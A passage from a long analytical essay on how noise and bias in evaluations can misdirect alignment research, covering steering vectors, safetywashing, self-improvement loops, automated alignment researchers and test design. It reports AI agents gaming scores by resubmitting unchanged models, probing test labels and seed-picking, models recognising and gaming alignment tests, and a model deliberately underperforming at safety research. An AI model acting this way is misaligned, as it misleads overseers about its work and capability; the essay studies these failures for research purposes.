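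Some evidence suggests that such differences are predictable. Researchers at Anthropic report in the May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether adding it will change behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these reports as preliminary. The finding concerns differences between features, whereas Tan and colleagues studied differences between inputs. Both results suggest that steering fails for reasons researchers could learn.

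Attempts to interpret steering vectors have also gone wrong systematically. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* explains why SAEs often give misleading interpretations of these vectors. Steering vectors differ from the inputs that SAEs learn to handle, and they can contain meaningful negative amounts of a feature. An SAE would therefore keep making the same kind of error on further steering vectors.

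So the early enthusiasm for steering vectors did weaken on retest, but this was because researchers looked beyond the average effect and added prompting as a baseline, not because the first results were lucky. There seems to be no published account of a laboratory or funder taking up or dropping steering because of a result that turned out to be lucky.

### A disagreement that more runs could settle

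Jose and Stastny found inoculation prompting helpful, but Golechha and colleagues did not. This disagreement looks more like a noise problem. When misalignment is rare, detecting a fall in its rate from 4% to 2% with 80% power takes about 1,140 independent answers per group, even if training runs do not vary at all.

Repeating the same measurements could change what people conclude here. The two groups also used different set-ups, so the treatment may work in one and not in the other. But nobody has documented staff or money moving because of either result, so the disagreement is only a possible case of misdirection.

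### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Richard Ren and colleagues described a different kind of failure in a 2024 paper on what they called "safetywashing". They combined models' results on general tests of ability into a single capability score, then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score across models. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lab that used such a benchmark to choose its safety research could end up favoring whatever makes models more capable.

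Noise can hide this problem. The observed correlation between two scores is roughly their true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the scores. If a safety benchmark has a true correlation of 0.9 with capability, but half the variance in its scores is noise, its observed correlation with a perfectly reliable capability score will be only 0.64. Adding more test items would bring the observed correlation closer to 0.9, which would help expose the flaw but would not make the benchmark a better measure of safety.

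Models that have learned to pass alignment tests are harder to deal with. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of test conversations. One also misbehaves in 2% of real conversations, while the other has learned to recognise tests and misbehaves in 10% of real conversations. Running ten thousand more test conversations would measure both test rates more precisely, but it would not reveal the difference in real use.

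Nobody knows how much alignment research these two failures have misdirected.

### How teams choose what to work on

Published explanations of priorities suggest that measured comparisons between methods are only one influence, and often not the main one. The Google DeepMind team's work on SAEs is the clearest example of a test that helped change a team's direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the wider change that followed. The team wanted to work directly on problems that matter for advanced AI going well, choose problems that suited its comparative advantage, and measure progress empirically. Comparative advantage depends on a team's people and tools, so it would be a reason to prefer some projects even if every benchmark were free of noise.

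Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its effort, from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that someone needs to investigate, including cyberattacks on real systems. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

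Measurements do matter in this account. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But this measures how urgent a problem is and doesn't rank the methods for solving it. An error in it could still send a team to the wrong problem, though the incidents would have remained a reason to change course.

Attention also follows ideas that excite people. Cammarata's essay drew widespread debate within days, before Goodfire had published its technical paper. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. This suggests that an argument with preliminary figures can interest people with a great deal of money,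 though it doesn't show that the essay decided anything.

Companies learn about each other's methods mainly from what they publish, according to Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that investigates risks from AI. She often talks to company researchers who read competitors' papers and safety reports to see how those companies approach alignment training or monitoring. A lucky result could therefore spread to other companies. But these documents usually leave out practical details needed to make full use of them, so a company that tried the method and failed might not know whether the method was flawed or it had applied the method badly.

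The evidence about funders is even weaker. Coefficient Giving's quick grant to Resolution backed a theoretical programme that did not depend on benchmark scores, but one grant is little evidence about the rest. No study appears to track alignment grants or staff over time and compare them with the results available when people made each decision. Without one, nobody can say what share of effort is guided by measured results and what share by argument, fashion or the skills of existing researchers.

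## Does automated research turn more noise into wrong choices?

Automation greatly inflates reported progress, but there is less evidence that it leads to worse methods. AI agents can try hundreds of variants and keep whichever scores best, so they have many chances to get a lucky score. In the experiments so far, noisy tests have sometimes kept agents from achieving much of the possible improvement, but have seldom left them with clearly worse results than they started with.

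### More attempts on the same test

Most automated research uses a simple loop. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a version in which an agent tries one modification after another and discards any that does not raise the score. An agent can run this loop day and night, but the test usually stays the same size because somebody has to write new items and a longer test slows every round.

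Trying more methods does not by itself make a lab's choices worse. When the scores are equally noisy, it raises the top-scoring method's true quality as well as how much its score overstates that quality.

This assumes the lab draws its methods from a fixed pool. In a loop, each candidate is a modification of the current winner, and most changes to something that already works make it worse. Agents can also raise a score without improving anything, for example by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data.

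### Models that rewrote their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models improve their own instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, it saw its current instruction and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. The loop tested these on the same selection set throughout the run and adopted the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also held out 600 items.

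Some runs scored every candidate on the held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. Only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the model and the task, improved on the instruction they would have replaced. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses and ran a larger study, with eight runs of 20 rounds for each setting. The table gives, in percentage points, the real gain in held-out accuracy and the inflation, which is the final selection-set score minus the final held-out accuracy.

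| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Larger model, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Smaller model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Smaller model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to much better instructions on TREC. On GSM8K the difference in real gains was small enough to be due to chance, and on Banking77 the models gained nothing with either set.

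The loops' own scores badly overstated their progress, but the loops did not clearly end up worse than they began. An earlier, smaller set of runs had suggested that accuracy on Banking77 fell while the selection score rose. In the larger study, with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points and real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could easily be chance. Four of the eight runs lost accuracy.

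Even 16 items filtered out most of the bad rewrites. Across the four settings, the loops with 16 items adopted 69 changes, of which 19 lowered held-out accuracy. That is 28%, although in most settings the large majority of later candidates were harmful. (The held-out scores have errors of 1.5 to 2 points themselves, so a few of these changes may be on the wrong side of the line.)

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not help. One rule required a statistically significant improvement, which on 16 items means that a candidate must beat the current version on at least five items, even if it does worse on none. On TREC, the smaller model adopted only two changes in eight runs under this rule and ended 7.4 points below the runs that kept whichever version scored higher. The larger model adopted one change and ended 12.3 points below.

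Another rule chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, and a third shrank its estimates toward expectations from a pilot study. With 16 items, these two rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below the simple rule on average. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results give no reason to expect either rule to improve on the simple one.

The inflated scores could still mislead the people who read them. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model on Banking77 from an instruction that already worked well. In the first four runs with 16 items, the loop's selection score rose by an average of 14.1 points while real accuracy did not change. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 3.3 points and real accuracy by 1.8. If two teams reported these gains, a manager who funded teams by reported gains would give more money to the one that used 16 items, even though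 its real accuracy had not improved.

Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### What a smaller test pays for

A smaller test uses fewer calls per candidate, so an agent can try more candidates with the same budget. Hu and Tang measured this trade-off with GEPA, a method that improves instructions by having a model reflect on its failures. After 2,250 test calls, GEPA had collected 91 candidate programs when it used 16 validation items and 9 when it used 256. The real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but with 16 items GEPA's validation score overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

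MIPROv2, another such program, chooses from a list of instructions it writes in advance, so it can't consider many more of them when the test is smaller. Its real gain on TREC was 5.8 points with a 16-item test and 11.4 points with a 256-item test. A larger test therefore seems most useful when the number of candidates is fixed. When an agent can keep producing new candidates, the extra attempts that a smaller test allows may make up for a noisier choice among them.

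Noise also arises when agents turn ideas into code. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several programs for each of a set of ideas about classifying tabular data. Two programs for the same idea often differ by about a point in accuracy, so an agent that writes only one may overrate or underrate the idea by chance.

Ning and colleagues compared choosing an idea by the score of one program with choosing it by the average score of five. The average loss from using one program was 0.00 points in one set-up and 0.14 in the other, and both could be due to chance. The best-scoring program scored about 0.4 points higher on average than new programs for the same idea, so its score exaggerated how good the idea was. Even so, choosing by one program worked nearly as well as choosing by five. The ideas often differed little in quality, which limited the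 loss from a wrong choice.

### How performance can fall while every step reports a gain

Hu and Tang describe mathematically a case in which keeping the better-scoring version makes a system steadily worse. Suppose every candidate is worse than the current version by the same amount m, and the loop draws new test items each round. If the best-scoring candidate appears to beat the current version with probability p, the expected loss per round is m·p. The loop adopts a candidate only when it appears better, so it reports a gain with every change.

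For example, suppose each rewrite is 2 points worse, the old and new versions get different results on one item in ten, and the four candidates share half of the variance of their errors. With 16 new items per round, a bell-curve approximation gives a 71% chance that the best-scoring candidate appears to be an improvement. When it does, the average reported gain is about 7 points. The loop actually loses about 1.4 points per round, or 28 points over 20 rounds. With 256 new items per round, it still loses about 15 points over the same 20 rounds.

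Someone who recorded only the gains would see steady progress and miss the fall in scores. Plotting the scores would reveal it, because the current version is also scored again on each new set of items.

This depends on the candidates being almost equally bad. If they differ a lot, even a noisy test tends to pick one of the less harmful ones, and sometimes a good one. Hu and Tang measured the spread of the candidates' true effects in twelve settings, and in eight of them the standard deviation was more than 5 points. The other four were all on Banking77, the task where their early runs had suggested a loss.

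Reusing the same items may also protect a loop from drifting. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 75% but got 14 of the 16 selection items right by luck. A new version must get at least 15 right to replace it. If its answers are independent of the old version's, a version with 65% accuracy has a 1% chance of replacing it. But one with 80% accuracy has only a 14% chance, so the lucky score also blocks real improvements.

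Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". In their runs with fully scored candidates, the share that beat the current version on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that was better on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, but nearly all the later improvements were too small to distinguish from zero.

The TREC runs with 16 items stopped 6 to 10 points short of those with 256. If lock-in explains the gap, noise misdirected the 16-item runs, because more rounds on the same items would probably not have closed it. Drawing new items each round should then have helped, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs. It is therefore still unclear whether the 16-item runs were stuck or only slow.

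### Gains that come from nothing, and gains that last

A model can appear to improve without changing. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 maths problems, taking one answer to each. It seemed to have learned 6 problems and lost 9. On harder problems, they took 128 answers per problem in each test. Of the 25 problems the model never solved in the first test, it solved 7 at least once in the second. A common measure would count these 7 as new abilities, giving an "expansion" rate of 28%.

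They then compared trained models with many repeated tests of the untrained one. Learning from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems, while three ways of learning from the model's own answers improved results on 0 to 2. So noise had made self-training look more useful than it was, but it did not hide the larger benefit of learning from a stronger model.

Other studies of self-improving AI systems have found gains that do not hold up. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined agents that keep written notes on past tasks. Their performance was supposed to rise by 1.5%, but it fell by 4.5% when the tasks came in a random order. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that agents' studies often use a single seed and give no estimate of variance, habits that "convert noise into apparent discovery".

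But some loops produce lasting improvements. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a research agent rewrite its own code for eight days. They work at Weco AI, which develops such agents. The agent doing the rewriting proposed 99 new versions, and the loop accepted seven based on their scores on data that the agents under test could not see.

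On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The rate of cheating on a separate set of programming tasks also fell from 55% to 32% during the run, although nobody had selected for this.

Noise limits some of the finer conclusions. A version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the last accepted changes did not improve results on every benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues also tried having an improved agent do the rewriting, but the results were too noisy to show whether it rewrote better than the engineers' agent, and further runs would have cost too much.

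### Agents that run alignment experiments

Anthropic has published two reports on agents that do alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score was

(a − w)/(c − w),

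where a is the accuracy of the strong model after this training, w is the accuracy of the weak model, and c is the accuracy that the strong model reaches with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

These gains only partly carried over to other tasks and a larger model. The agents had worked on judging which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best idea also worked on checking maths and code, but their second idea worked on maths and failed on code. The second idea relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker for code. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a larger Claude model with the company's usual training system, it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

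The original scores were partly due to luck. The agents could submit as many results as they liked, so the test set became a way to select results. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next generation. But the failure on code had a different cause, which more test items from the chat task would not have revealed.

Some of the agents' tricks had nothing to do with noise. An agent could work out the correct answer to a test item by changing one prediction and checking whether its score rose. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

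The second report describes gains that carried over much better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour, and compared the results on three to five benchmarks. Each method's score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any one benchmark did not improve.

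The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If all ten methods were useless, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced nearly all of the problems in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

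The size of the gains is less certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each top score is too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. This affects their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas scored lower. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

The agents also tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, so the false score probably had little effect on which method was chosen.

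The choice of benchmarks mattered more. When the agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise to others, and a larger version of that benchmark would not have solved this.

Automation might also narrow the range of methods tested. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% were to teach it to prefer good answers to bad ones. If agents mostly refine one approach, a different method that gets one unlucky result may never be tested again.

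The evidence on whether this does harm is mixed. Wen and colleagues saw faster progress and better final scores when they assigned each agent a different direction. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents human researchers' ideas to start from. When they required agents to propose more novel methods, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

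Agents have an advantage over human researchers in recovering rejected ideas because they can record every failure, whereas people often publish only what worked. A lab could use the agents' records to choose which failed methods to test again.

### Research that is hard to judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Their argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways.

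One such task is deciding how much a test result reveals about an advanced system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining many results into an overall estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues also mention deciding which research directions deserve more resources, so an agent that helped set priorities would be doing this kind of task.

Some researchers argue that training agents to win human approval makes their remaining mistakes harder to find, because reviewers reject the mistakes they notice and training then favours those they miss. Some of these misses could be noise. If a tired reviewer misses one flawed argument in twenty at random, an agent that submits twenty flawed arguments has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A second reviewer would probably catch it.

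But Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about blind spots that reviewers share. If no reviewer understands why an argument is wrong, asking more of them will not help. A shared blind spot is a form of bias, and so are most of the other errors they describe. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model under test, a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. Future agents might also produce arguments that people cannot follow.

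Their point about correlated evidence applies to both noise and bias. Ten studies of a new model may seem to provide strong evidence that it is safe, but they provide much less if all ten depend on the same assumption. If the errors in N equally precise results have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, ten results are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 5. Agents that share training data and methods could therefore produce a great deal of research without adding much evidence.

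Writing new prompts would help if the agents' results had only their prompts in common, but not if the agents all relied on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has usually corrected its mistakes through further work. They doubt that alignment can rely on this, because a lab might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is mostly theoretical and does not establish how often automated research will produce such mistakes.

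### The case for delegating what can be measured

Chen and colleagues cite this argument in favour of automating a different kind of work, on problems with benchmarks that people have chosen in advance. The score then determines whether a method works, so agents have less opportunity to mislead a human judge. Chen and colleagues also grant that their results may not apply to open-ended research.

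frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, goes further and argues that the field should delegate as many measurable safety tasks as possible. Examples include making models resistant to jailbreaks and finding hidden flaws that researchers have planted in a model. Anyone can check the resulting number, so a lab could give such tasks even to an AI system that it does not fully trust. People would then have more time to study threats, interpret surprising results and design new measurements.

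The post proposes a large benchmark of these tasks, on which companies would compete for the highest score. Companies already measure and train their models' ability to do research that makes AI more capable, and frmsaul wants safety research to improve just as quickly. The benchmark could also help detect models that deliberately do badly at safety research. OpenAI reported catching GPT-6 Astra doing this.

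frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. So the post and Bowkis and colleagues agree on more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in emphasis, because frmsaul expects automation to give people more time for the hard judgements, while Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over more and more of those judgements.

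In *SAEScientist-Bench*, one of the existing benchmarks that frmsaul mentions, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept from among more than 131,000. The best agent scored 65.8, while features chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents often misread the results of their own experiments, which suggests that they are not yet ready to do this work unsupervised.

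The top three agents scored 65.8, 65.4 and 65.0, each averaged over three runs. These differences are smaller than the noise, so a company that used them to claim it had the best AI safety researcher would mostly be reporting luck. A lab that used the ranking to choose an agent would lose little, since the three are probably about equally good at the task. The 20-point gap between the agents and the experts is far too large to be noise, and is more useful to a lab deciding what to delegate.

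## How much delay does it take to prevent misdirection?

A few extra tests are usually enough to identify the better of two methods when the gap between them is at least five percentage points. When the gap is only one point, researchers may well still favour the worse method after sixteen tests, but they lose little by doing so. Repeating a measurement with new prompts and new training runs takes extra time but corrects mistakes that would otherwise have lasted, so researchers can partly choose whether noise delays or misdirects them.

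Suppose a lab compares two methods on 150 prompts each, repeats the test with new prompts, and pools all the results. The chance that the worse method is still ahead falls as follows:

| Tests of each method | 5-point gap | 5-point gap, training runs vary | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 27% | 43% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% | 40% |
| 4 | 4% | 11% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 4% | 31% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 24% |

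In the third column, training runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the lab trains a new model for every test. If it kept testing the same two models, no number of prompts would bring the chance below 19%.

The first few repeats remove most of the loss from wrong choices. With a 5-point gap and no variation between runs, this loss averages about 1 point after one test and 0.2 points after four. The eighth test reduces it by only about 0.02 points.

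The lab can save time by checking results as they come in and stopping once one method is far enough ahead. Suppose it gives both methods equal numbers of new prompts and stops once one has produced 16 more harmful answers than the other. With failure rates of 45% and 50%, it will pick the better method 96% of the time, after an average of about 295 prompts per method. A fixed-length test would need about 620 per method for the same accuracy. The lab would stop after about 64 prompts per method on average if the rates were 25% and 50%, and after about 510 if the methods were equally good.

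The saving is therefore smallest for close comparisons. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that distinguishing models of similar quality may require almost the full test. They add that testing in stages can take longer overall, because each stage has to wait for the one before.

### Sixteen measurements

Repeats also use up tests that could have gone to other methods. Suppose a lab can afford 16 measurements in total. The formula for the winner's expected quality, h·s·k, gives these results, where s is again the standard deviation of true quality:

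| Use of the 16 measurements | Noise variance equal to quality variance | Noise variance 16 times quality variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 methods, once each | 1.25s | 0.43s |
| 8 methods, twice each | 1.16s | 0.47s |
| 4 methods, four times each | 0.92s | 0.46s |
| 2 methods, eight times each | 0.53s | 0.33s |

With moderate noise, the lab does best by testing every method once. With very heavy noise, testing four methods four times each is better than testing sixteen once each, and testing eight twice each is slightly better than both. The four-method plan becomes better than the sixteen-method plan when the noise variance is about seven times the quality variance.

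In the running example, 150 prompts per test give noise of about 4 points, and s, the standard deviation of the methods' quality, is also 4 points. Testing widely then yields a winner 5.0 points better than average, compared with 3.7 points for testing four methods thoroughly. The noise variance would be 16 times greater if the lab used only about ten prompts per test. It would also be 16 times greater relative to the variance in quality if s were only 1 point, but then testing widely would yield 0.43 points and testing thoroughly 0.46, so the choice would hardly matter. A lab that doesn't know how noisy its tests are therefore risks more by testing too few methods than by testing too many.

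Testing widely does make the winning score less believable. With moderate noise, the winner of 16 single tests scores 1.25s too high on average, compared with 0.23s for the winner of four repeated tests. A lab that must use the score itself to justify a large training run may reasonably prefer the narrower search.

### Screening first and retesting the leaders

A two-stage design combines both plans by testing many methods once, then retesting the leaders on fresh prompts. Suppose the lab can take 32 measurements and the noise is moderate. Testing 16 methods twice each yields a winner about 5.8 points better than average. Testing all 16 once and the top four another four times yields one about 6.2 points better, because the lab doesn't repeat tests of methods that are probably poor. A perfect test of the 16 would yield a winner 7.1 points better.

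Screening can drop the best method, and in this example it does so roughly one time in four. A larger shortlist would lower the risk but leave fewer repeats for each finalist.

The prompts in the second stage have to be new, because reusing the old ones would repeat the luck that put the leaders ahead. When choosing among the finalists, the lab should still average all five measurements of each. For reporting the result, *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, a paper on searches for genetic markers, explains that a significance test is simple if it uses only second-stage data, but must correct for the selection if it also uses first-stage data. If the lab picks the best of four finalists by their second-stage scores, the winner's score is again a little too high. To get an unbiased score, the lab has to test the winner on a third set of prompts.

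Plant and animal breeders have faced this trade-off for decades. *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* simulated a programme that could test 14,000 offspring, and the best plan was to test 112 candidates with 125 offspring each. *More bang for your buck* simulated maize programmes in sub-Saharan Africa that crossed every new line with four test plants in the first stage and then advanced 65% of the lines, which is very little screening however precise the tests are. Using two test plants instead cut costs by 23% on average. When the simulated programmes spent the savings on trying more lines, they advanced only 18% to 26% of them and made more progress in each breeding cycle.

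AI-driven searches already use such designs. One version of *AdaEva* (2026), a system for evaluating algorithms written by language models, discards a fixed share of the candidates after each round and tests the survivors more thoroughly. Another version discards a candidate only after a statistical test shows it is inferior.

Screening can also waste effort. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared a two-stage plan with spreading human judgements evenly across types of prompt. The two-stage plan was better at detecting a difference between systems when a few types of prompt accounted for most of it, but worse when every type contributed a little.

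### A few outstanding methods or many small improvements

How widely to search also depends on how unequal the methods are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, model a company that has many ideas for its product and a limited number of users to test them on. The company adopts an idea if the evidence suggests it would improve the product. They find that the company should run a few large tests when most of the gains come from typical ideas, but many small ones when a few ideas are far better than the rest.

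Suppose the chance that an idea's benefit exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so outstanding ideas are more common when α is lower. A small test with n users can detect only benefits above a threshold proportional to 1/√n. The test's value is the sum of the benefits above that threshold, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

If α is 2, a test's value grows with √n. Dividing one test's users among four ideas gives four tests worth half as much each, which doubles the total value. If α is 5, the value grows with n², so each of the four tests is worth a sixteenth as much and the total falls to a quarter. One large test and four small ones are equally valuable when α is 3.

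Many small tests worked better in the 16-measurement example, even though quality followed a bell curve, which has very few outstanding methods. The lab had to choose one of the 16 methods, so even weak evidence improved its choice. The company, by contrast, can keep its product as it is, and its average idea makes the product worse, so a weak test seldom gives it enough reason to change. A lab whose established method beats most new ones is in the same position as the company.

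Even then, the best size for a large test may be well below what the usual 80% power standard requires. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give the example of a firm with 1,000 business units, where testing an idea in all of them would cost 1% of revenue. The best plan uses 110 units and gains 0.16% of revenue on average. A conventional power calculation gives 890 units, and a firm that tests that many loses about 0.5% of revenue on average, mostly because of the test's cost. With other numbers, the conventional calculation could give too small a test.

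*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the first paper, applied the model to about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. For the main measure, how often users found what they were looking for, it estimated α at 1.15, well inside the range where many small tests are better. Running 20% more experiments, each with fewer users, would have raised the expected gains by about 18%. But for two measures of long-term use, it estimated α at about 4, in the range where large tests are better.

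Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the Bing results to other settings. They also warn that faulty experiments can produce extreme results that look like outstanding ideas. In a safety test, a bug that returns blank answers would have this effect. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) adds that the Azevedo model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of implementing the winning ideas. Both matter in alignment research, where people may spend a year building on a false success.

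Nobody seems to have estimated α for alignment methods. That would require measuring hundreds of methods in the same way, and the records of automated researchers may be the first data of that kind. Until then, it is reasonable to guess that variants of one training method mostly differ by a few points, while different approaches can differ by far more. Nadaf's intervention, for instance, cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, which a small test would have detected easily. This favours small tests of many different approaches and larger tests for choosing between variants. But a small test measures only how a model behaves in the test. If behaviour in real use is as hard to change as Bing's long-term measures, small tests will reveal little about it.

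### Tests that people use again and again

Writing new prompts for every comparison is expensive, so labs reuse old ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a way for a competition to limit what entrants learn from a reused test. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the entrant sees their previous best again.

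Suppose the margin is 5 points and a team's best failure rate so far is 35%. If its next model scores 32%, the team sees 35% again, but if the model scores 28%, the team sees 30%. So a team that tries hundreds of random changes can no longer collect those that lowered the score by a point through luck.

Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items, even if entrants design each submission using all earlier scores. Ignoring constants, the Ladder's limit for 1,000 submissions and 50,000 items is about 5 points, compared with the 14 points possible on an ordinary leaderboard. With 150 items, the limit is about 36 points, so the guarantee is almost useless for a small safety test.

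The Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as the usual method on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, because entrants had overfitted very little. Its protection weakens when one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A lab that runs ten agents on one test should therefore treat them as a single entrant.

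The Ladder also hides small real improvements, much as strict acceptance rules did in Hu and Tang's loops. If a method improves by 2 points at a time, a team may give up on it before the gains add up to 5.

A newer correction changes only how the result of the search is reported. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider a lab that tries many prompts for a model and reports the score of the best. In their procedure, the lab fixes its shortlist after the search, then takes a set of items it did not use in the search and splits them in half at random. It uses scores on one half to set each candidate's weight, then combines scores on the other half with those weights to get the result. The lab repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

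In tests of 11 models on maths and law questions, reporting the best candidate's score gave results averaging 1 to 3 points above the reference value. In one set of 44 comparisons, that score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt only 21 times, while the new procedure was right 42 times.

Part of that difference comes from what the procedure measures. In the main experiments, the weights were nearly equal. If one prompt has 40% accuracy and another has 30%, they get weights of about 52% and 48%, and the reported figure is about 35%. A lab that will use only the better prompt needs the 40% figure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes luck with differences between reporting rules. The weights can favour the leader more strongly, but the error bars became too narrow when candidates were nearly tied and the leader got all the weight. Either way,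 the procedure makes the report more accurate without finding a better prompt.

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Choosing test items carefully can make each measurement much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. They fitted a model from educational testing in which the chance of a safe answer is

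1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level of safety on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. An item provides information equal to a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe answer. An item that a model passes half the time is therefore worth about five items, equally sharp, that it passes 95% of the time. An adaptive test picks the most informative item, updates its estimate of θ after the answer, and picks again.

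About ten such items were enough to estimate a model's score on three of the benchmarks, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This cut the cost by 97% to 99% compared with the full benchmarks. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

These savings make frequent checks practical, but they help less with close comparisons. In one study, a fixed test of 25 well-chosen items measured how strictly models refuse, with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is precise enough to separate most of the 192 models, which ranged from very small to very large, but not enough to reliably separate two methods with failure rates of 45% and 50%, which differ by only 0.05. The savings also don't reduce the number of training runs a lab needs.

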